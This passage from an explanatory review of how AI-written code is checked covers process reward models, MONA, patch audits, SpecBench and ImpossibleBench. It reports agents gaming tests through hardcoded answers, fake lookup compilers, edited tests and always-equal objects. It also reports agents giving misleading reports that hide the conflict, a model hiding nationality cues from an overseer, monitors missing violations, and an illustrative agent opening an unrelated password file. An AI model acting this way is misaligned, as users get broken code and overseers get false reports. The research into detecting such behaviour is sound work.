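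Ma and colleagues conclude that the specification has to be formal. Agents given one in structured English passed the hidden tests 97.8% of the time, but they passed both those tests and a search for counterexamples only 80.0% of the time. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the judges, rather than that search, assessed the patches written from formal specifications. The judges approved 99.3% of the cases they saw. That may mean the patches were very good or the judges were lenient, and running the same search on those patches would help to show which.

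### Reviewing the specification

These methods change what a person has to read: the rule and the generator for a property-based test, the checker for a runtime check, and the specification and the axioms for a proof. Ma and colleagues accept that nothing can formally guarantee that a specification matches what somebody meant in ordinary language.

For a small change, this may require more reading than before. The median fix in SWE-bench Verified adds four lines and removes two, while the median file containing its specification, reference implementation and proof has between 100 and 151 lines, depending on the verifier. The comparison is more favourable for larger changes. The SWE-Bench Pro fixes change about 146 lines on average, but their specifications describe no more functions than those for the small fixes. A specification can also stay the same when the code changes. If somebody rewrites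 the Matplotlib function to make it faster, nobody needs to review the rule about the rectangle again.

Such a specification cannot check changes that don't affect the values the code computes. In 22 of the 266 Python tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, the original fix was a change of this kind, such as renaming or moving code. A reviewer has to judge these changes by reading them or by using other tests.

A reviewer may also have to decide what the program should do. In one task from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, a function returned a list of thresholds whose first value could be greater than 1. The bug report proposed capping the values at 1, but the maintainers made the first one infinite. A verifier could confirm that either version meets a specification written for it, so someone who knows how people use the thresholds has to choose between them.

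## Whether source code counts as process or as outcome

So far, test results have counted as outcome feedback, and reading the source code has counted as process feedback. According to the fourth view, both labels depend on the task.

Whether source code counts as process or outcome depends on what was requested. Suppose someone asks how many leap years there were from 1896 to 1904, and a model answers by writing and running a short program. The number is the outcome, and the program is part of the process. The right answer is two. If the model used program B's rule, it would also count 1900 and answer three, and a reader could find the mistake in the program as a teacher finds one in a pupil's written steps. If someone instead requests a leap-year function, the source code is the outcome, and the process is whatever the model did to write it, such as planning, drafting and running tests.

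Running a program can also provide a record of the process, in addition to a pass or fail result. Jung, Zhou and Chen (2025), in *Code Execution as Grounded Supervision for LLM Reasoning*, ran Python programs under a debugger that recorded each executed line and the values of the variables. A model rewrote these records as ordinary step-by-step reasoning, which was used to train other models. A stronger model checked 200 samples and found the intermediate steps correct in 91.5% of cases, compared with 73% when a model had written the reasoning without such a record. The training modestly raised a small model's average score on five benchmarks, from 56.7% to 58.5%.

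### Four meanings of "process"

Research on AI-generated code uses the word for at least four things:

- **The lines of an unfinished program.** Dai, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Process Supervision-Guided Policy Optimization for Code Generation*, score a program's *prefixes*. A prefix is everything from the first line up to a chosen point. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Process-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, score lines or blocks of lines.
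- **The finished source.** This is the meaning behind Ought's remark about programmers who reason through each function and line, and behind the idea that code review is process supervision.
- **The model's reasoning before it writes the code.** Li, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *CodePRM*, build a scorer for these thoughts with the help of execution results. Fan, Zhang and colleagues, in *ReCode*, train one on improved and worsened versions of the same reasoning.
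- **The agent's trajectory.** Some reward systems score each action an agent takes. Yu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Through Execution*, come close to this meaning by treating each new version of a program as one step.

A single leap-year submission shows how much the choice matters. An agent receives the task and the five original tests. It reasons that a year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, unless it is a century year. Its first draft fails the test for 2000. The agent notes that the test expects true for 2000 and decides to make an exception for that year. Along the way it opens a file of customer passwords that has nothing to do with the task. It then submits this program, which passes all five tests:

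```python
def program_f(year):
    if year % 4 != 0:
        return False
    if year % 100 == 0:
        return year == 2000
    return True
```

Program F is wrong for 1600, 2400 and every other multiple of 400 except 2000.

| What the judge examines | What a careful judge could find | What the judge would still miss |
|---|---|---|
| The program, line by line | The first four lines could begin a correct program, but the fifth spoils it | Why the agent wrote the fifth line; the password file |
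| The finished source | 1600 and 2400 come out wrong | The same |
| The reasoning before the final version | The agent did not know the 400-year rule and made an exception to satisfy a test | Any slip between the plan and the code; the password file |
| The trajectory | The exception followed a failed test; the agent opened the password file | Any thinking that the agent did not write down |

The agent's reasoning also helps a developer tell a mistake from a shortcut. The source code would be identical if the agent had written that the real rule involves 400 but that only 2000 appears in the tests. That would be a more serious problem than not knowing the calendar rule, because the agent would have knowingly written incorrect code that passes the tests.

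### Finding the first bad line with tests

A *process reward model* gives a score to each step of a piece of work. Lightman and colleagues trained theirs on labels from people. Dai and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese company ByteDance, wanted labels for code without paying anyone to read it, so they computed them from unit tests:

1. The model writes a complete program.
2. The researchers cut it off at the middle line and let the model finish it up to 20 times.
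3. They run each finished version on the tests. If at least one version passes them all, the prefix counts as good. Otherwise it counts as bad.
4. After a good prefix they try a longer one, and after a bad prefix a shorter one. This is a *binary search*, which halves the range of possible lines each time.
5. Every line before the first bad prefix gets the label +1, and every line from there on gets −1.
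6. The reward model learns to predict these labels from the text of each prefix.

Suppose someone adds a test for 2400, which program F fails. The search begins with the first three lines. The model can easily finish them correctly, so the next prefix is five lines long. This prefix is bad because the fifth line has already returned false for 2400, and no later line can change that except by defining the function again. The next prefix is four lines long. The model can follow it with `return year % 400 == 0` and a last line that returns true, so it is good, and the fifth line is the first bad one. The search took three rounds instead of six, and the saving grows with the length of the program.

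The labels also depend on how good the model is. If it has a 5% chance of finishing a good prefix correctly, all 20 attempts fail about 36% of the time, and the search then marks a good line as bad. A label is therefore an estimate of whether this particular model can still succeed from that point.

Dai and colleagues used the reward model to give the model in training a small extra reward at the end of each line, and to set the starting point for the algorithm's running estimate of how well an attempt was going. With both, the share of LiveCodeBench problems solved at the first attempt rose from 27.5% to 30.1% for one small model and from 28.2% to 29.8% for another. The benefit came from answers longer than about 100 tokens (words or parts of words), while on shorter answers the line scores made no difference or did slight harm. Both models are far behind today's, but the pattern makes sense,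 since a long program can have errors in more places and a single score at the end does not help the model find them.

The models also learned to exploit the line scores. They could collect more reward by writing more lines, so Dai and colleagues divided each line's reward by the number of lines. Adding comments was another easy way to collect reward, so the researchers gave comments a label of 0.

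### Why the labels share the tests' blind spots

With only the five original tests, the same search finds nothing wrong with program F. The whole program passes, so every prefix of it has at least one successful ending, namely the rest of the program. Any wrong program that passes its tests likewise gets +1 on every line, provided the search never overlooks a successful ending. Conversely, a mistaken test can make the search mark correct code as wrong. If a test expected true for 1900, this would happen to the line `return year % 400 == 0` in a correct program.

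Labels of this kind distribute a program's test results across its lines. They add information about where a failing program went wrong, which can speed up learning, but not about what the program should do.

Dai and colleagues expected little benefit from checking the steps of programs that pass their tests. They argue that a model can reach the right answer in mathematics through faulty reasoning, but a wrong program is unlikely to pass several unit tests. They therefore cut the weight of the line scores to a tenth once a program had passed every test. Later evidence suggests they were too optimistic about unit tests, at least for bug fixes. Ma and colleagues searched for counterexamples and rejected nearly a third of the patches that had passed every hidden test, although some of the rejected patches may have been acceptable alternatives.

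In an earlier version of their paper, Ye and colleagues report running into the blind spots of tests. They began with correct solutions to problems from MBPP, a collection of simple Python exercises with three tests each, and had a model rewrite one line at a time, sometimes changing what the line did and sometimes keeping its effect the same. They then ran each altered program on its tests and labelled the new line by whether the program passed. Some altered lines contained errors but still passed every test, so Ye and colleagues had a model write more tests.

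The same thing would happen with program A. Suppose the rewriting model replaces `year % 400 == 0` with `year % 500 == 0`. The year 2000 is divisible by both numbers, so the altered program passes all five tests, and the procedure labels a wrong line as good. Adding a test for 1900 would not catch the error, because 1900 is divisible by neither number, but a test for 2400 would, because 2400 is divisible by 400 and not by 500.

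The final version of the paper uses harder problems, from the APPS+ set, and labels blocks as well as lines. Ye and colleagues compare two training algorithms: proximal policy optimization (PPO), which here uses a process reward model, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns directly from pairs of good and bad code. The best method based only on outcomes was an earlier system, StepCoder, whose result they took from the StepCoder paper.

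| Method | Feedback | Problems solved at the first attempt |
|---|---|---|
| StepCoder | Outcome | 36.1% |
| PPO | Each line | 35.2% |
| DPO | Each line | 36.7% |
| DPO | Each block | 38.8% |

Ye and colleagues conclude that process supervision works better, especially on hard problems. The table only partly supports this. With PPO, line labels did worse than StepCoder, though better than three other outcome-based methods. The clear improvement came with DPO, but no run used DPO with whole-program labels, so part of the gain may be due to the algorithm. The advantage of blocks over lines is easier to interpret, because the algorithm stayed the same. Code is already divided into lines, but a line is not necessarily a useful step, and Ye and colleagues suggest that unimportant lines interfere with training.

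### What a judge can add

A reader who knows the calendar can reject `return year == 2000` even though every test passes. The rejection adds information beyond the test results because it draws on the reader's knowledge of the specification. Judging a single line rather than the whole program contributes little to this gain, since the same reader could have rejected the whole program and explained why in one sentence.

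Yu and colleagues wanted a judge that also detects faults that a pass-or-fail reward does not penalise, such as a needlessly slow sorting method. Their system combines two scores without training any model. At each step, a model writes its reasoning and a full program. The system runs the program on unit tests, which the model may also have written, and measures its speed and complexity. The same model then criticises the attempt and gives it a second score. The system keeps the attempts with the best weighted sum of the two scores and develops them further.

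On 162 contest-style problems, a small Qwen model solved 59.9% with this method, but only 38.3% when it scored each line of its reasoning instead of waiting for a finished program to run. Yu and colleagues explain that scoring single lines means judging an incomplete thought. When the method was used without the execution results, the model solved 43.8% of the problems, compared with 55.6% without the written reasoning. The programs' running time also rose, from 84% of the reference solutions' time to 125% without the reasoning and about 200% without the execution results. Running the code therefore improved both correctness and speed more than the written reasoning did.

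The study also illustrates how hard it is to judge reasoning line by line. Three authors each spent 12 hours checking steps, and their agreement, corrected for chance, was only 0.44, where 1 is perfect. A reward model trained on the 836 steps they kept did much worse than the combined method. So few examples make this a weak test of human labels, but collecting more labels would not fix the low agreement.

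Rewarding reasoning as well as execution results does not automatically close the gaps in the tests. *ReCode* makes its reward for good reasoning conditional on strict execution results, so that a model can't earn it when the code fails. A wrong program that passes its tests can still meet that condition.

### Approval before a step or reward for its results

Steven Byrnes (2023) takes the fourth view further in *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"*. When an AI alternates between thinking and printing the next step of a plan, each printed step is the outcome of the hidden thinking before it, even though the steps look like a process. Calling this arrangement process-based is therefore, in Byrnes's words, "almost a shell game". Likewise, the fifth line of program F is both a step towards the finished program and the outcome of a computation that nobody has seen.

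Byrnes found a firmer distinction in a proposal by Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk. What matters there is whether the training signal arrives before a step has any consequences:

1. The AI thinks in isolation, without access to the internet or to people.
2. It proposes a step, such as sending a particular email.
3. Now and then, auditors stop the AI at this point and judge how good the proposal looks, without carrying it out.
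4. Their verdict adjusts only the thinking that led to this proposal, and not any earlier step.

Even if the AI thinks for five hours and its thinking is unreadable, the method still counts as process-based, because the AI never receives a reward for the results of its actions. It therefore cannot learn from experience that a harmful trick leads to reward.

Code review can supervise either process or outcome, depending on whether the reviewer relies on test results. An engineer who reads a patch and judges it before anyone runs it is approving it in advance. If the same engineer looks at the test results first and bases the judgment on them, the feedback on the same patch rewards results. The line labels of Dai and colleagues also reward results, because the search labels a prefix by finishing the program and running it.

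### An agent that writes its own tests

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind developed a training method based on approval in advance, *MONA* (short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), and tried it on programming. The optimization is myopic, or short-sighted, because each step earns only its own reward, but an overseer can set that reward higher if the step seems likely to be useful later.

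In the experiment, a model turned a written request into ten test cases, then wrote a program to pass them. Another model scored the tests from 0 to 1 for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the task they covered. The program's score was the share of tests it passed, minus a small penalty for long code. The model was Gemini 1.5 Flash, which is now old, and it was instructed to act as a bad programmer so that training had room to improve it.

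For the leap-year task, the model might write ten tests for 1901, 1902, 1903 and other ordinary years, all expecting false. Each test is correct, and a program that always returns false passes them all. Or it might write a varied set that includes 1900, and then submit program B, which fails that one test. Leaving out the small penalties, the scores are:

| Tests | Score for the tests | Program | Score for the program | Sum |
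|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten ordinary years | 1 | Always returns false | 1 | 2 |
| A varied set with 1900 | 1 | Program B | 0.9 | 1.9 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the test-writing step with the sum, so it pushes the model towards the useless tests. MONA credits that step with 1 in both cases, which removes this incentive. It still rewards improvement in the program-writing step, because on the varied tests program A would earn 1 and program B only 0.9.

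Over ten runs, ordinary training led to high scores on the model's own tests but poor scores on good held-out tests. The model had learned to write tests that all had the same expected output. MONA led to lower scores on the model's own tests but better scores on the held-out tests. Both methods used the same scores from the same judges, so the difference came from which step each score could influence.

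MONA prevents only tricks that need more than one step. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the model could still, in its second step, recognise the test inputs and return the expected output for each, as program C does. Somebody has to catch that within the step, for example by reading the program. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step the largest unit that the overseer can judge accurately.

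A second experiment shows why approval must not depend on results. A model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer. In one version, they set the approval for each rewrite by giving it to a frozen copy of the decision-maker and scoring the decision. The model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its rewrite, even though each step still earned only its own reward. For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues explicitly rule out several automatic methods of scoring steps. The approval method in this experiment is much like the way Dai and colleagues label lines, which also involves letting a model finish the job and checking the result.

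Requiring approval in advance can block good ideas that the reviewer cannot recognise. Byrnes imagines an AI that is designing an aeroplane and proposes to ask a bolt supplier about the temperature at which the factory treats its steel. This may be an excellent idea, but an auditor who has not followed the project cannot distinguish it from many similar questions that lead nowhere. Byrnes suspects that a powerful AI trained on such approval might achieve nothing significant, but warns that this view rests on assumptions about future AI that may not apply to language models. Hüffner's three-instruction leap-year function is a small example of the same problem. Training on test results could reward a model for discovering it, but few reviewers would approve it in advance without a long explanation.

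A small follow-up, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), gives some support to this worry. It uses a simple grid game in which an agent should push one block into a hole but can earn more by blocking a camera and pushing in two. With ideal approval, the agent behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. With the best of the overseers that had learned what to approve, the agent never cheated but did the job only 11.9% of the time. These trials used limited resources and a toy world, so better training may well improve that figure. Farquhar and colleagues thought the systems of early 2025 probably did not need MONA, and they recommended closer monitoring instead.

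### Which errors go unseen

Whether source code is called process or outcome does not change which errors go unnoticed, though a critic could accept that the labels depend on the task and still argue that it does. Feedback cannot separate two pieces of work that look the same to the judge. A judge who sees only the results of the five tests cannot tell programs A, B and C apart. A judge who reads the source can see the fault in program B, but cannot distinguish two agents that both submit program A, even if one of them has opened the password file.

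This is a strong objection to the conclusion that the choice between tests and code review is only a matter of terminology. It is weaker against the fourth view itself, whose supporters can reply that the words "process" and "outcome" are a poor guide to what supervision misses. Dai and colleagues' line labels count as process supervision in the literature, yet with the five original tests, their method would label every line of program F correct. A customer who knows the calendar and reads the finished program would reject it, even though the customer is judging an outcome.

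To predict which errors will slip through, a developer needs to know what the judge sees, whether the verdict comes from tests or from an understanding of the task, and whether the judge gives it before or after seeing the results. For the line labels, the judge sees a prefix of the code and takes the verdict from the tests after seeing the results. A reviewer who reads a patch before anyone runs it sees the source and relies on an understanding of the task.

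## Programs that pass their tests by special-casing or overfitting

Well before language models wrote much code, researchers were asking how often programs that pass their tests are wrong. In *automated program repair*, a tool takes a buggy program and a set of tests, at least one of which the program fails. The tool tries small changes to the code until it finds a patch that passes every test. The developers of GenProg, a prominent repair tool, reported that it fixed 55 of 105 bugs.

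*An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015), by Qi, Long and colleagues, examined the patches from GenProg and two similar tools. They called a patch *plausible* if the patched program gave the right output for every test input, and *correct* if the patch removed the bug.

| Tool | Bugs attempted | Reported as fixed | Plausible patch | Correct patch |
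|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 105 | 55 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 105 | 54 | 27 | 3 |

Many of the reported fixes were not even plausible, because some tests checked only that the program ended without an error code and ignored its output. Most of the plausible patches just removed functionality, for example by deleting a line or making a function stop early. This was true of 104 of GenProg's 110 plausible patches, which included several for some bugs. Some patches created security holes. Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality. It found plausible patches for 27 bugs and correct ones for 3, at least as many as any of the other tools.

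Stronger tests can reject a wrong program, but they do little to help a program generator that cannot produce a right one. When Qi and colleagues gave GenProg extra tests that exposed its wrong patches, it found no patches. *Test Case Generation for Program Repair* (2017) describes a similar result on 224 bugs in Java programs, where extra tests changed the patches but were not effective at turning wrong ones into right ones.

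*Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, by Smith, Barr and colleagues, measured *test overfitting* in patches produced by automated repair tools. A solution overfits when it passes the tests it was developed against but fails on other inputs that the specification covers. The study used 998 buggy student versions of six small programs from a first programming course. Each program had two independent test suites, one written by the instructor from the assignment's requirements and one generated by the researchers with a tool that looks for inputs to exercise every branch of a model solution. The repair tools worked with the instructor's tests, and the generated tests were held out. The median patch passed all of the instructor's tests and 75% of the generated ones.

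Patches overfitted more when the repair tools had fewer tests. If a program already passed most of its tests, the tools were as likely to break working behaviour as to fix a bug. Students who fixed their own programs also overfitted, although they could see only how many tests had passed. Le, Thung and colleagues later found overfitting in tools that derive patches by logical analysis instead of trial and error.

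According to *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (2016), plausible but wrong patches are relatively common, so a tool that searches more or less at random needs information beyond the tests to find a correct one. Language models have such information because they can use the bug report and were trained on a great deal of working code, so GenProg's record of 2 correct patches among 18 plausible ones is a poor guide to current models. Researchers still distinguish plausible patches from correct ones. In *Empirical Evaluation of Large Language Models in Automated Program Repair* (2025), a model's patch is plausible if it passes every test, and correct if two of the researchers also read it and judge that it does the same as the developer's fix.

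### Recent audits of passing patches

Reading every passing patch by hand is slow, so Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TESTJACK*, automated the job. They audited 4,487 patches that had passed the tests of five coding benchmarks. The patches came from recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The audit works as follows:

1. An AI agent divides the task description into separate requirements and notes which of them the official tests check and which the patch seems to meet.
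2. For each suspected fault, the agent writes a new test. The test counts only if the patch fails it and the benchmark's reference solution passes.
3. A second agent compares the test with the task description and rejects it if it demands something that the description does not.
4. If the description only implies a requirement and most models miss it, the fault counts against the description and not against the patch.

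| Benchmark | Passing patches | Share that the audit found wrong |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 7.6% |
| SkillsBench (13 coding tasks) | 55 | 18.2% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 751 | 29.2% |
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 43.5% |
| SWE-Marathon (2 tasks) | 28 | 53.6% |
| All five | 4,487 | 34.4% |

The overall figure of about one in three mostly reflects DeepSWE, which supplied 80% of the wrong patches. Its creators wrote their tests by hand to accept any working solution and to avoid the weaknesses of tests taken from old pull requests, but some of the tests were still weak.

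The figures for the two SWE-bench sets are much lower than the 31.5% and roughly 72% of patches that Ma and colleagues rejected in their search for counterexamples. The two teams audited different models, and only Yao and colleagues required the task description to call for the tested behaviour. This suggests that many of the patches Ma and colleagues rejected were acceptable alternatives, and that the lower figures are more accurate.

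Even the lower figures depend on how strictly the task descriptions are read. One DeepSWE task was to make a monitoring tool announce that a service is working again after a set number of successful checks, and to include a count of those checks. After two successes, the reference solution reports a count of 0 because it resets the counter first. All seven passing patches that Yao and colleagues examined report 2. The description does not settle which count is right, so the audit classified this as a fault in the description. Yao and colleagues also tried a simpler audit on DeepSWE, SkillsBench and SWE-Marathon, in which they ran each new test on every patch for the same task. It rejected 1,863 of 2,931 patches, but the full audit had rejected only about half of those. They attribute the disagreement mainly to unclear descriptions.

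The audit can also miss faults, because it stops after three rounds of writing tests for each patch and cannot detect a fault that the reference solution shares. On current evidence, the share of passing programs that are wrong ranges from under a tenth to about two fifths on the three benchmarks with many patches, and no single rate applies to passing programs in general.

### Gaps that grow with the size of the program

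The patches in these audits mostly change existing software. In SpecBench, agents build whole programs, and Zhao and colleagues compare the results of the visible tests of single features with those of the held-out tests that combine them. If s_visible is the share of visible tests a program passes and s_held-out is the share of held-out tests, the gap is

Δ = s_visible − s_held-out.

Agents passed nearly all the visible tests on tasks of every size, but the largest gaps grew with program size. The 90th percentile of the gap, which one run in ten exceeds, rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the reference solution's length. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines. Length explains only about a fifth of the variation in the gap (R² = 0.21).

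One of the worst cases was the 2,900-line "compiler". The agent ran the visible test programs through GCC, an established compiler, and stored their outputs in a table. The fake compiler looked up each program's stored output and produced machine instructions to print it. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search procedure, AIDE, chose the fake compiler over the real one because it scored higher on the visible tests.

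The failure in the database task was more ordinary. One agent's program passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. The agent had written separate code for joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups, and each part worked on its own. But when a query joined employees to their departments and then grouped the result by department, the grouping code could not find the columns that the join had added.

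An obvious remedy is to show the agent some tests that combine features. This reduced the gap on the database task from 35 points to 9, but the task has only 11 held-out tests, so the improvement amounts to about three tests. The gap grew by 25 points on the compiler task and hardly changed on several others. Zhao and colleagues conclude that such tests help when the agent could have made the features work together but had no signal to do so, and that they can backfire when the combinations are hard to get right.

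#### Is the gap a measure of cheating?

Zhao and colleagues call Δ the "reward hacking gap" and write that a positive value reflects an agent gaming the visible tests. That wording is too strong for most of their cases. They inspected the programs and found that deliberate exploits were rare. Far more often, features failed to work together or the agent had overlooked unusual inputs. They write that the database failure was not deliberate reward hacking.

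A gap can also appear when an agent only makes ordinary mistakes. If each feature of a program works 95% of the time, independently of the others, the program will pass about 95% of the tests of single features but only about 81% (0.95⁴) of the tests that need four features at once, a gap of 14 points. Zhao and colleagues also found larger gaps in weaker models, as one would expect if much of the gap reflects a lack of skill. To find out how much of the gap comes from fitting the visible tests, researchers could have agents build the same programs without seeing the tests and compare the gaps.

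Zhao and colleagues' extra case study comes close to such a comparison. Claude Opus 4.6 had written a 186,000-line C compiler under human supervision, and neither the model nor its supervisor had used SpecBench's tests. The compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones, a gap of 14.5 points. Almost all of the gap came from invalid programs that the compiler should have rejected, such as one that calls a two-parameter function with three arguments. The developers had relied on a large collection of valid C programs, so their tests did not reveal that the compiler accepted invalid ones. Zhao and colleagues present this as reward hacking too, but "incomplete tests" is a more accurate description.

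The benchmark shows that a nearly perfect score on the visible tests is weak evidence that a large program works. The newest models it tested are now out of date, and stronger models had smaller gaps, so current agents would probably do better on these 30 tasks.

### Tests that contradict the specification

To measure deliberate violations, researchers need tasks that an honest mistake cannot pass. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) creates such tasks by changing the tests to contradict the specification. In the leap-year task, for instance, the specification could keep the Gregorian rule while a new test requires the program to return true for 1900. No program can follow the rule and pass that test, so any pass is a violation.

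Zhong and colleagues used a model to alter tests from SWE-bench Verified and LiveCodeBench's contest problems. In the "one-off" version, the model changed one expected result. In the "conflicting" version, it added a second test with a different expected result for the same input. For the SWE-bench tasks, they kept an altered test only if both the original fix and the unrepaired code failed it. They told agents not to modify the tests. In their strict instructions, they also told agents to stop and explain if a test contradicted the specification.

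The models cheated often on the SWE-bench tasks. GPT-5, the strongest model in the study, passed 76% of the one-off tasks. The table gives rates for the conflicting version:

| Model | Strict instructions | Looser instructions | Strict instructions and a way to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54% | 66% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 50% | 55% | a much smaller reduction |
| o3 | 49% | – | 12% |

Agents could stop by submitting a fixed phrase that asked for human help, which ended the task immediately. Without that phrase, they had to keep working and received a report of the failed tests after each attempt. Across all models, allowing several attempts instead of one raised the violation rate from 33% to 38%. Agents also violated the specification more often on tasks whose original versions were easy.

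Instructions made a bigger difference on the contest problems. When Zhong and colleagues asked for a program that followed the specification and passed all tests, GPT-5 violated the specification in 92% of the tasks where the two conflicted. When they told it to stop if the tests were wrong, the rate fell to 1%. The same change reduced o3's rate from over 85% to 33%.

Hiding the tests reduced violations to nearly zero, but the agents then solved fewer ordinary tasks. Letting agents read the tests but not change them restored their normal performance. This worked well against Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing tests, but it did not stop agents from writing code that recognises a test. Besides editing tests and special-casing, some agents kept a hidden record of earlier calls so that the same input could give different answers, and some returned objects that count as equal to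 whatever a test compares them with. OpenAI's models used all four methods, while the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mainly edited the tests.

Zhong and colleagues also had two Claude models search records of the agents' work for violations. These monitors caught 86% to 89% of the violations on contest problems. On the larger SWE-bench tasks, the weaker monitor caught 42% to 50% and the stronger one 57% to 65%. The monitors missed some violations because the agents had given plausible reasons for them, such as keeping the program compatible with older versions.

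#### Newer models and conflicting instructions

Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, tried the same idea with newer models on 20 small Python tasks. Each task had five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. One task was to write a function that recognises palindromes while ignoring capitals and punctuation, but one of its tests required the function to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". Each model made 120 attempts.

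| Model | Attempts with a violation | Of these, attempts in which it edited the tests | Violations it explained clearly in its report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | – | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65% | 9 of 78 | 29% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 69% | 18 of 83 | 36% |
| Kimi K3 | 69% | 0 of 83 | 84% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 0 of 103 | 18% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 0 of 120 | 0% |

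The two Claude models reported the faulty test in 238 of their 240 attempts. The other five models usually rewrote their solutions to pass it. Some attempts included a note that a human auditor would review every file change. With this note, Kimi K3 cheated in 26 of 60 attempts, down from 57 of 60, and GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating rate fell from 97% to 75%. The note made no clear difference to the other three models.

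One objection is that the instructions conflicted. The agent was told to follow the specification, but also that the task would be accepted when all tests passed. An agent that satisfied the faulty test may have inferred that the customer cared more about acceptance than about the specification. Ozer and Nti's last experiment supports this objection. They added guidance that the specification takes priority, and that the agent should leave a contradictory test failing and explain the conflict. None of the seven models cheated in the 280 attempts that followed.

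Unclear priorities do not excuse hiding the conflict, however. In 97% of the 467 violations, the agent's reasoning showed that it recognised the contradiction, and in 34% the agent called its own approach a hack, hardcoding or cheating. But only 30% of the final reports explained the conflict clearly. Kimi K3 usually told the user what it had done and asked for the test to be corrected, so a customer could have fixed the problem. Gemini 3.6 Flash never explained the conflict, and about half of its reports stated or implied that the code followed the specification.

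These rates measure what models do when honest work cannot pass the tests, not how often a program is wrong when the tests and the specification agree. *CheatBench* (2026), which covers ten kinds of work including software engineering, also finds cheating common among current agents. It counts a software task as positive if the agent cheats in any recorded attempt, so its software figures can't be compared directly with per-attempt rates.

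### Which faults tests and readers can find

The cases so far fall into four kinds, and held-out tests and code review are not equally good at finding each of them.

| Kind | Example | Would held-out tests show it? | Would a reading show it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Lookup*: the program returns stored answers for inputs it recognises | Program C; the 2,900-line "compiler" | Yes, unless it stores only a few inputs | Yes, quickly |
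| *Partial heuristic*: the program uses a rule that works for the tests and some other inputs | Program B | Only if they include an input for which the rule fails | Only if the reader knows what the full rule should be |
| *Missing interaction*: the parts work separately but not together | The SpecBench database | Yes, if they use the parts together | Possibly, but it is hard in a large program |
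| *Altered test*: the agent changes the check | An edited expected result | They show whether the program is right, but not that the agent changed a test | Yes, if the reader also sees the changes to the test files |

A large lookup table fails as soon as a tester tries new inputs, but a lookup for a single input is much harder to find by testing. In a task that involved finding an item in a sorted list by binary search, where one test was faulty, Gemini 3.6 Flash wrote a correct search and added a line that returned the faulty test's expected answer for that test's exact list and target. Held-out tests would pass unless they used the same list and target, but someone reading the code would see the extra line at once.

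Partial heuristics are harder for readers to spot, because the code may look like a sensible solution. One patch that Yao and colleagues audited was for Open Library, an online book catalogue. When the program moves readers' notes from one catalogue entry to another, some may clash with notes already there. The program should keep the clashing notes, count them and move the rest. The only new test had one clashing note and no others to move. GPT-5.6 Sol's patch reports one failure however many notes clash, and then abandons the whole move. The patch would fail a test with two clashes. A careful reader might question the fixed number, but the example in the task description also includes the phrase "one failure", so Yao and colleagues make no claim about the model's intent.

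The intent is easier to see in another task, where a test required one compressed file to be smaller than another and the patch cut bytes off the end of the first file until it was. A comment beside this code reads "Just force it to be strictly smaller if possible". The shortened file is no longer valid compressed data, so a test that decompressed it would have failed. The comment would also have warned anyone who read it.

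Parts of a program often fail to work together because some code is missing. In a task for Navidrome, a music server, the program had to find the image files for each album and save their locations in a database. GPT-5.6 Sol's patch finds the files and adds a field for them to the program, but never adds the matching column to the database, so the program can't save the locations. The only graded test checked that the program could find a file called `cover.jpg`. Some of the project's older tests fail on this patch because the column doesn't exist, but the benchmark did not run them. A reviewer would have to notice that the patch lacks a file, because every line in it looks reasonable. This kind of failure was the most common in SpecBench. For large programs, a test that follows data from one end to the other is therefore likely to find more such faults than reading each part.

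To guard against altered tests, the grader can keep a clean copy and restore it before scoring, so that the agent's edits don't affect the result. Restoring the tests does not reveal that the agent edited them, however. In an impossible task, an agent that corrects the faulty test may submit a program that follows the specification exactly. The program would then rightly pass held-out tests, even though the agent broke an explicit instruction. The violation would be visible only in the list of changed files or the agent's trajectory.

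A program can pass a test by returning an object that redefines equality so that it counts as equal to anything. Restoring the original test files does not help, because the program did not change them. It can also pass held-out tests if they compare results in the same way. A grader can prevent this by converting the output to plain text or numbers before comparing it, and a reviewer can find the code that redefines equality.

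## What reviewers catch, reject and miss

A reviewer can find code that redefines equality only by looking at the right line and understanding what it does. People who argue for reading source code assume that reviewers often do this. Researchers have tested that assumption since the 1970s, first with people checking short programs and more recently with models checking patches to large projects.

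### Reading against testing in controlled experiments

The best result for reading comes from Basili and Selby (1985), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*. They recruited 42 advanced students and 32 professionals from NASA and Computer Sciences Corporation, who had ten years' experience on average. Each person checked three short programs, using a different method for each:

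- **Code reading.** The reader used Linger and colleagues' stepwise abstraction and compared the resulting summary with the specification.
- **Functional testing.** The tester saw the specification but not the source, chose inputs and ran the program on them.
- **Structural testing.** The tester read the source and chose inputs that together ran every statement. The specification came only afterwards, for judging the outputs.

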